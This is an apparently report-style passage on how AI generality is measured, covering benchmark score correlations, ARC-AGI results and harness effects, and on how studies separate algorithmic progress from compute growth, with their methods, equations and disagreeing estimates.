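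A system can also have a broad profile without being able to cope with unfamiliar situations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the psychometric definition treats breadth as coverage of domains and does not require a system to transfer its abilities to novel conditions. Chollet wanted to measure that transfer, so a rising AGI Score cannot show whether systems have become more general in his sense.

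### How methods spread to new domains

The evidence of growing generality is clearer for methods than for systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and its designers supplied it with board features that mattered in Go. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

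AlphaZero followed two months later and applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind's engineers still had to give it the rules, because its tree search worked by simulating legal moves. MuZero (2019) mostly removed that requirement by learning its own model of how each move changes the game. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari video games, whose rules nobody could have conveniently written out.

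At each step, the same method covered more games with less human knowledge. Only the method became more general, however, because DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, as it had with DQN. These games also provide a clear score and unlimited practice, unlike most human work.

Google researchers introduced the transformer architecture in 2017 to translate English into German and French, and it has since spread to many other uses. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and calculates how much each one should influence the others, and researchers soon found that almost any data can serve as tokens. In 2018, researchers used transformers for general-purpose text models. In 2020, a Google team cut photographs into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Researchers later used related designs to predict protein structures and transcribe speech.

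DeepMind's Gato (2022) went beyond a general method to a general system. One transformer with a single set of parameters performed 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. Gato learned mostly by imitating demonstrations, many of them from specialised programs, so it showed that one network can hold many skills but not that it can acquire them efficiently.

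This history is strong evidence that methods have become more general. But it covers successes, so it provides little evidence about the domains where people tried a transformer and gave up. No one recorded how much human effort each move to a new domain took, which Brundage wanted to count. The protein models, for instance, needed a good deal of specialised design around the transformer.

### What correlated scores can show

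Researchers can examine finished systems by giving many models many tests and checking whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. They can then use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden scores, or factors, that would reproduce the pattern. A single general factor usually accounts for roughly 40 to 50% of the differences in people's results on mental tests.

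The figure is higher for language models. David Ilić (2023) found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance across 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied about 100 models and attributed roughly 80% of the variance to the first component and 97% to the first three. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and thought three factors fitted better than one. They named these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

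The first factor could arise without any general intelligence. Among children aged 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and running speed are strongly correlated because older children are ahead on all three, even though height does not help anyone learn words. The size of a language model may play the same role as a child's age. If more compute improves every skill, a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will produce a large common factor, even if the skills have nothing else in common. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which suggests that scale explains much of the factor.

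Shared training data would have a similar effect. Most developers train on much the same internet text, and many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models, so a sample of 1,232 models contains far fewer than 1,232 independent cases. A study of models with equal compute and different data would be more informative. The existing studies do show that a new benchmark of the usual kind adds little evidence of breadth, because a model's other scores already predict most of the result.

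ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), developed by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), avoids some of these problems by starting from the questions. A language model follows written guidelines to rate each question on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and specialised knowledge. Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time, much as METR defines a time horizon.

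The result is a profile of 18 abilities. Unlike a factor score, it does not change when someone adds a few weak models to the sample. Zhou and colleagues found that newer models were usually better than older ones, though not on every scale, and that reasoning models had improved at abstraction and social inference as well as logic. The profiles also predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a given question correctly, with around 88% accuracy. Gains across several abilities are better evidence of growing generality than another high average score. However, the models tested are now old, and a profile covers only the demands that researchers thought to include.

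### ARC-AGI and the effect of the harness

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark to go with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need very little knowledge, so memorising facts should not help. Two harder versions have followed. In the second, ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and must discover the goal.

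| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3, about 3% (April 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% (September 2026) |

Language models scored poorly on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark for about five years. On the third version, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by July 2026, four months after that version was released, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

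ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a much higher score for Astra, 99.9%, with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% score in declaring the benchmark saturated.

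The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the Italian company noze, concludes that a score that varies this much with the harness measures the whole system rather than the model alone. The warning is fair, and only the Standard results should be compared with those of earlier models. But the adapter gives Astra no information about the games. It lets the model keep its own reasoning, so the 99.9% is still evidence of what Astra can work out when it can remember what it has done.

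Astra learned the games quickly by human standards. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

This comes close to Chollet's definition, but counting actions measures only a system's experience within the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for everything the system had before it started playing, which for Astra includes the results of an enormous training run. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of what people do.

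### Where current systems are uneven

Epoch AI calculates separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering by applying its method to the benchmarks in each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 performs in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160, but does less well in other areas. GPT-6 Astra is stronger in mathematics than in software engineering by this measure.

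Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, in most generations, Anthropic's Claude models have been better at software than their general scores suggest. Ho and colleagues had noticed something similar in the errors of their single-number model. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the model predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues took these errors as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things.

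Such gaps can close quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% at the start of the year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether mathematics improved along with everything else or Anthropic concentrated on mathematics.

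Epoch scales each of these subject scores to the same level as the general ECI, so they can't show whether mathematics as a whole has advanced faster than software engineering. And because difficulty in the ECI is estimated from models' scores, the index would not reveal a subject that people find easy but every model performs very badly on.

Models can also be uneven within one subject. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, as coding agents. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench (56% to 37%), where agents work through a command line, but lower on DeepSWE (68% to 72%), another coding benchmark. A single coding score would show only that Astra is better overall.

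Benchmarks don't measure some of the unevenness that users complain about. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one blogger's judgment, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. If he is right, a model can improve at the tasks developers measure while getting no better, or even worse, at understanding what people want, which nearly every job requires.

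### Has training simply widened to cover the tests?

A sceptic can accept all of these scores and still deny that AI systems are becoming more general. Developers now train models on mathematics, code, images, computer use and much else, so a model may pass tests in more subjects only because its training covered more subjects. On this view, the model has many narrow skills but is no better than earlier models at tasks those skills don't cover.

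Some evidence suggests that higher scores can partly reflect familiarity with the tests. The version of o3 that scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 had trained on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it made the format familiar. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks to test whether models had learned a general skill or only remembered common cases. GPT-4 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly in ordinary base 10, but did much worse in base 9, although the procedure is the same. Reasoning models have since become far better at this sort of problem, but the experiment is still a good way to tell the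 two apart.

One answer is that it doesn't matter how a system acquired its breadth. Someone who learned medicine, law and carpentry through three separate courses can still do all three. If generality means coverage, as it does for Hendrycks and colleagues, then wider training is how developers achieve it. Their definition also offers some protection against choosing tests that flatter a system. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, psychologists fixed the structure of the ten domains in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones in which a system does badly. This answer works for coverage, but it concedes Chollet's point. If every new skill needs its own training data, a system will always be weak wherever nobody has collected any.

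Unfamiliar tests are better evidence of generality. ARC Prize does not publish the games in its main ARC-AGI-3 test set, so Astra could not have learned their solutions from published copies. A high score on these games is difficult to explain if the model only has skills that OpenAI taught it one at a time. However, OpenAI could have trained it on similar games in the six months after the public examples came out, and we could not tell this from a high score.

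The most interesting claim of transfer is Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Robot control is far from the writing and coding that people mostly use Claude for, and it falls outside the ten domains of the AGI Score.

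If Fable 5.2 picked up this ability from training on other things, that is strong evidence of a more general system. But a model "never explicitly trained" on a task may still have been trained heavily on other robot tasks, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. A developer could make a much more convincing case by naming a whole field in advance, keeping it out of training for several generations of models, and publishing each generation's score in that field.

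## How can better algorithms be told apart from more computing power?

Researchers separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power by working out how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older AI system's result.

Researchers could instead hold compute fixed and measure how much the results improve. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this with a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He added modern training techniques, kept the network the same size, and cut its error rate by about 60%. Methods had clearly improved, but it is hard to say whether this is more or less progress than a better score in translation. Savings in compute are easier to compare because they have the same unit for every task. Even gains on a single test are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point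 out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%.

### Compute-efficiency gain and effective compute

The compute-efficiency gain expresses this saving as a factor. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain since a reference year. If the methods of 2023 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a training run of 10^22 FLOP in 2023 has an effective compute of 10^23 FLOP in 2020 terms.

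Most studies report the pace of progress as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. With a halving time of T months, methods become 2^(12/T) times as efficient each year. This yearly factor rises steeply as the halving time gets shorter, from about 1.4 for 24 months to 1.7 for 16 months, 2.8 for 8 months and 8 for 4 months.

### Retraining networks to match AlexNet

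Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, chose the accuracy of AlexNet as their fixed result. AlexNet is the neural network whose 2012 results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, started the current wave of interest in the field. The version they trained included the right label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images.

They then compared about 15 well-known networks. They trained nearly all of them from scratch with public code, mostly using the suggested settings, but got the training figures for EfficientNet from its designers. For each network, they counted the epochs (complete passes through the training images) needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, then multiplied that number by the images per epoch and the FLOP per image to get the compute used. The table shows the networks that held the efficiency record at some point.

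| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in compute per epoch | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet took one-eleventh as many epochs to train as AlexNet, but each epoch used about 2.6 times as much compute, so the total compute was only 4.3 times lower. By 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had fallen 44-fold, which Hernandez and Brown express as a halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, hardware whose efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, would have improved 11-fold.

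Comparing actual training runs that reached the same result is the most direct way to measure the gain, but some small decisions had a large effect. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, mattered more. At first, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy after 31 epochs, just when the schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network they trained except AlexNet, and this often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. A factor of four is equivalent to two of the roughly five and a half halvings of computing power that make up a 44-fold gain.

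The method measures only catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to do something a model could already do. It leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself, even though older methods might have needed vastly more compute to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all. Hernandez and Brown guess that simply enlarging DQN, the Atari program, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. They therefore think their figure may greatly understate progress in image classification.

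Hernandez and Brown also made a rough estimate of growth in effective compute. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency on the AlexNet task rose 25-fold over the same period, and multiplying the two gives a 7.5 million-fold increase. Hernandez and Brown call this calculation more speculative than the rest of their work. It applies a gain measured on image networks to the largest systems of 2018, which played games or processed language. The few other tasks they examined had improved at different rates. In translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system had fallen 61-fold in three years.

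### One equation for many image networks

The choice of accuracy target can greatly change the result. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a network's first guess. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's, but only 0.67 months, or about three weeks, for 88%. Early methods could reach 60% with a modest amount of extra compute but might never have reached 88%, so almost any later method that does looks like an enormous saving in compute.

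Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used results at every level of accuracy. They gathered published figures for more than a hundred networks and fitted a single equation to them:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(training images)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, and C and D stand for effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale. Because accuracy is the product of the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data limits it. The full version also allows for random noise.

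The calendar year represents algorithmic progress in the equation. C rises if a developer uses more compute or if time passes, so comparing the two coefficients shows how much extra compute would have the same effect as a year of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated α_compute at 0.154 and α_year at 0.159. Doubling compute therefore raises C by 0.154 × 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), or 0.107. Time alone raises C by the same amount in 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months.

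They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant refitting the equation to random samples drawn from their own data, in which some networks appeared several times and others not at all. The average halving time was 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25. They found no clear improvement in how efficiently the networks used data.

Nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu's main explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which fits their own finding about targets. They also suggest that the retrained AlexNet benefited from newer software libraries. This second explanation is less convincing, since faster libraries mostly save time and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. But Hernandez and Brown thought their copy of AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original, which would have made the old method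 look more efficient than it was.

### The same approach for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of test text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, and found 231 models with all the details they needed.

The model's loss measures its performance, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which equals e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

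Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. To include algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

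N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A model from a later year performs as if it had more parameters (N) and more training text (D) than it has. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of these effective quantities, g_N and g_D, add. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance therefore halves every 0.693 / (g_N + g_D) years.

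Each growth rate is a ratio of two fitted values. For text, dividing the rate at which the text term shrinks (0.036 a year in logarithms) by how strongly it shrinks with more text (β = 0.040) gives g_D = 0.90. The same calculation for parameters, 0.004 / 0.068, gives g_N = 0.06. Together, the two rates imply a halving time of about 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues got from bootstrapping.

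They tried about 90 versions of the equation. Some had separate constants for each test set, for example, and others allowed the exponents α and β to change over time. They compared the versions by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting each version to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing result. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test set but a single rate of progress, and it accounts for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. It sets E to zero because the data were too poor to estimate it. When they included E, the halving time barely changed.

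### Why the paper has two published intervals

The March 2024 preprint gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version published later that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also gives about 8 months, but with a wider interval of 2 to 22 months. The table shows where these figures come from. The yearly factors are calculated from the halving times.

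| Version and method | Median halving time | Interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Preprint, ten best equations pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months | 2.9 (1.6–256) |
| NeurIPS, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months | 3.9 (2.1–12) |
| NeurIPS, all forms of the equation pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months | 3.0 (1.4–133) |

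The preprint's headline interval is for the preferred equation alone. The NeurIPS interval pools the estimates from many forms of the equation, so it also includes the uncertainty about which form is right. The preprint's own pooled interval was already almost as wide. A difference in confidence level cannot explain the change, because the NeurIPS abstract calls its wider range a 90% interval, and a 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one. (The body of the same paper calls it a 95% interval.)

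The preferred equation's estimate of the halving time also fell, from 8.4 months to 6.1. The yearly fall in the text term barely changed, from 0.036 to 0.038, but Ho and colleagues now estimated a smaller benefit from extra text, with β at 0.030 instead of 0.040. If extra text helps less, more of it is needed to match one year's improvement in methods, so algorithms appear to have improved faster. Estimating the halving time accurately therefore requires an accurate estimate of what developers would have gained from scale alone.

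The wider interval is the better guide, since nobody knows the correct equation. Its fast end implies a 133-fold gain every year, though Ho and colleagues doubt that such speeds are realistic. They also compared models with about the same loss, without using an equation. In the preprint, this gave halving times of about 6 months for the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 15 months for the level of Megatron-LM, a larger model from Nvidia. There is good evidence for a substantial gain each year, but not enough to tell whether it is a doubling or a quadrupling.

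### Dividing the credit

How much of the improvement in AI came from algorithms depends on how quickly compute grew, as well as on the halving time. Extending their trend from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues get an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical training compute grew roughly a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for a little under 60% of this growth and algorithms for the rest. But the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no direct comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

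Both teams also took particular pairs of models and divided the actual improvement in performance from one to the other between algorithms and compute. This is difficult because the value of a better algorithm depends on how much compute it has. In an invented example, an old network scores 60%. A better algorithm alone would raise its score to 70%, more compute alone to 75%, and both together to 80%. The algorithm adds 10 of the 20 points if it comes first but only 5 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives the algorithm 7.5 points and compute 12.5.

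Using Shapley values, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute between 25% and 71% of the improvement in image networks to algorithms, depending on which two networks they compare. They attribute 29% to 50% to compute and the rest to larger sets of training images. For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute only 5% to 40% to algorithms. They count larger training sets as part of compute scaling, which explains some of the difference.

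In both fields the algorithms' share is smaller for later pairs of models. In the preprint, algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network (a design that reads text one token at a time) to a 2016 one, but for only 5% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 in 2019. Ho and colleagues think the share fell because developers began to spend much more on compute. They found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed when they compared its rate before and after a cutoff year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always faster, usually by a small amount, but the difference was very pronounced for the 2017 cutoff.

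### Compute and calendar time rise together

The most serious weakness of the statistical method is that developers kept using more compute while their algorithms improved. Suppose each model in a dataset uses four times as much compute as the previous year's model and has a 6% lower loss. More compute, better algorithms, or any mixture of the two could explain the whole improvement. Only models that depart from the trend, such as a small recent one or an unusually large old one, help to separate these explanations.

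Real data contain some of these exceptions, but not many. When Ho and colleagues refitted their equation without the transformers, which left about half the data, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from −31 to 35 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse, so the smaller dataset was not enough to establish progress. Even with the full data, they could not tell whether newer methods made better use of parameters or of text, since the two effects were statistically significant together but not separately.

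Retraining avoids this problem because the experimenters decide how much compute each method gets. But training old methods at the scale of the largest modern systems would be extremely expensive, and that is the scale of most interest.

Researchers also choose which methods to scale up. If they use large amounts of compute only on methods that have done well in small trials, the biggest models will tend to have the best algorithms for their year. An equation that uses only the calendar year to represent algorithm quality will then credit some of that advantage to compute, so the bias need not favour algorithms.

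### What the residual contains

Economists have the same difficulty when they measure productivity. Using a method that Robert Solow published in 1957, they subtract the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour can explain, and treat the remainder as technical progress. If output grows by 3% a year and capital and labour explain 1.8 points of that, the productivity residual is 1.2 points. Moses Abramovitz, another economist, called this residual a measure of our ignorance. Part of it is better technology, but it also includes any improvement in workers' education that the labour figures missed and any mistakes in measuring capital.

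The year terms in the AI equations are a residual of the same kind. They absorb the effect of anything that changed steadily over time and isn't already in the equation. Better training data is the clearest example. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, researchers included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in the training text while keeping its total amount the same. The perplexity of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia text fell from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the change in data had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. This is an extreme case because the test text also came from Wikipedia. The equation also can't separate better filtering of existing text, which is arguably an improvement in method, from buying or writing better text, which is not.

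Models can also now use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from this change was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress as a whole. This gain probably belongs in the residual, since several new algorithms were designed to make long texts practical to process. But someone measuring how well a method learns from a given amount of text would want to exclude it.

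Small errors in measured loss can become large errors in estimated compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Ho and colleagues estimated in the preprint that the switch to the transformer lowered loss by only 4.6%, equivalent to using about seven times as much compute (95% interval: 3.3 to 46). Differences in how researchers prepare the test text can change perplexity by around 10%, or about a year of progress. Such differences only widen the interval if they are random, but a gradual shift towards more favourable testing methods would make algorithms appear to improve faster than they did.

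Ho and colleagues reply that testing methods are unlikely to have become 10% more favourable every year. This is a good argument that most of the trend is real. It is weaker support for the exact rate, because two or three one-off changes over eleven years could still shift the estimate noticeably.

The residual also leaves out improvements made after pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues studied only this stage, so they did not count improvements such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step. Their data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and the image studies end earlier. All these rates describe past progress, and researchers have published newer estimates since 2025.

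### One multiplier for every scale

Ho and colleagues assume in their equation that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a tiny experiment and in the largest training run. This lets them report a single halving time, but they doubt that it is true. Some tricks help small models but stop helping as the models grow. Other improvements do little until there is a lot of compute, and older designs such as recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. For example, Karpathy found that a miniature transformer performed poorly with the same compute as the 1989 network he reproduced.

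If gains depend on scale, developers training models at different scales will have seen different rates of algorithmic progress over the same period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Epoch AI, where several of Ho's co-authors worked, likewise warns in its summary of the preprint against using the estimate to predict how well models with small compute budgets will perform.

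The published results could not settle whether better algorithms help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues tested versions of the equation in which better algorithms changed the exponents, so that progress helped more at some scales than at others. These versions explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, almost as much as the preferred version, which uses one multiplier at every scale. Both kinds of equation fit the same 231 models well, but they give very different estimates of progress for models much smaller or larger than those in the data.

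## How fast are algorithms improving, and why do the estimates differ?

Estimates of algorithmic progress published since 2025 range from a factor of 1.6 a year to a factor of nearly 60. A model that takes 1,000 computers to train this year would take 625 next year at the lower rate, or about 17 at the higher rate. Poor data explain some of the disagreement, but the researchers also measured different things.

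Many people still use the older figure of about threefold a year, from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. This range matches the interval for the preferred equation in the preprint of Ho's study (1.8 to 6.3), so it almost certainly comes from that study, which covers pre-training up to 2023.

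The newer estimates come from several sources. Ho and colleagues (2025) derived one from the capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) compares the training compute of models with similar scores. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices companies charge for using models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates the gain with training data and model size held constant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) reviews the evidence and gives Ho's best guess.

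| Estimate | Period | What is held fixed | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2012–2023 | Pre-training performance | 2–6× | — |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Score on a ten-benchmark index | 16× | 2–30,000× |
| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Score on a ten-benchmark index | 57× | 2–30,000× |
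| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024–November 2025 | Benchmark score, with hardware prices removed | 3× | — |
| Gundlach | — | Training data and model size | 1.6× | — |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Recent years | Capability, counting all training compute | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges in the last column are not comparable. Ho and colleagues' range covers the results from three families of models. Scher's covers the results at different levels of capability, and he estimates 20× overall, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The range in Ho's essay is also an 80% interval. Like Scher's interval, it is a personal judgment, and Ho warns that his could change from one day to the next.

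### From scores and prices to a yearly rate

Ho and colleagues assume a simple relation between a model's capability and its training compute:

C = k × log(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k sets how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

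To estimate k, they looked for model families that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same algorithms and training data. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data to estimate it, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The same figures imply that better methods would have added about 0.3 units of capability a year without any increase in compute, compared with the actual rise of 0.55 at the frontier.

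Scher estimated progress without an equation for capability, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on Artificial Analysis's index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of 12 score levels, he identified the first model in his data to reach that level and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these points gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median of the 12 rates was 16× a year, and an average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was 57×.

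Prices reflect the computing needed to use a model rather than to train it. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then modelled the logarithm of this cost as a function of the model's score and time. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and on AIME-style competition mathematics. Counting tokens matters because a newer model may have a lower price per token but use many more of them. Earlier studies of token prices alone had found falls by a factor of up to 1,000 a year.

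Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in price. Companies may also have cut their profit margins, so Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which sell for little more than the cost of the hardware because any company can run them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3× a year. This matches the 2024 figure for training only by coincidence.

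### One set of models, two rates

The slope k has a large effect on the estimated algorithmic gain. Suppose this year's best model used four times as much training compute as last year's and scores 0.55 units higher. The table shows the algorithmic gain between these two models, first with the slope Ho and colleagues found for Llama 2 and then with the slope they found for Llama 3.1.

| | Llama 2 slope (k = 0.20) | Llama 3.1 slope (k = 0.12) |
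|---|---|---|
| Improvement due to compute, k × log(4) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Improvement left for algorithms | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Compute-efficiency gain | about 4× | about 24× |

A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes more of the improvement to algorithms, and it makes each unit of improvement equivalent to more compute. This invented pair is close to the actual results of 4× a year with the Llama 2 slope and 20× with the Llama 3.1 slope. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

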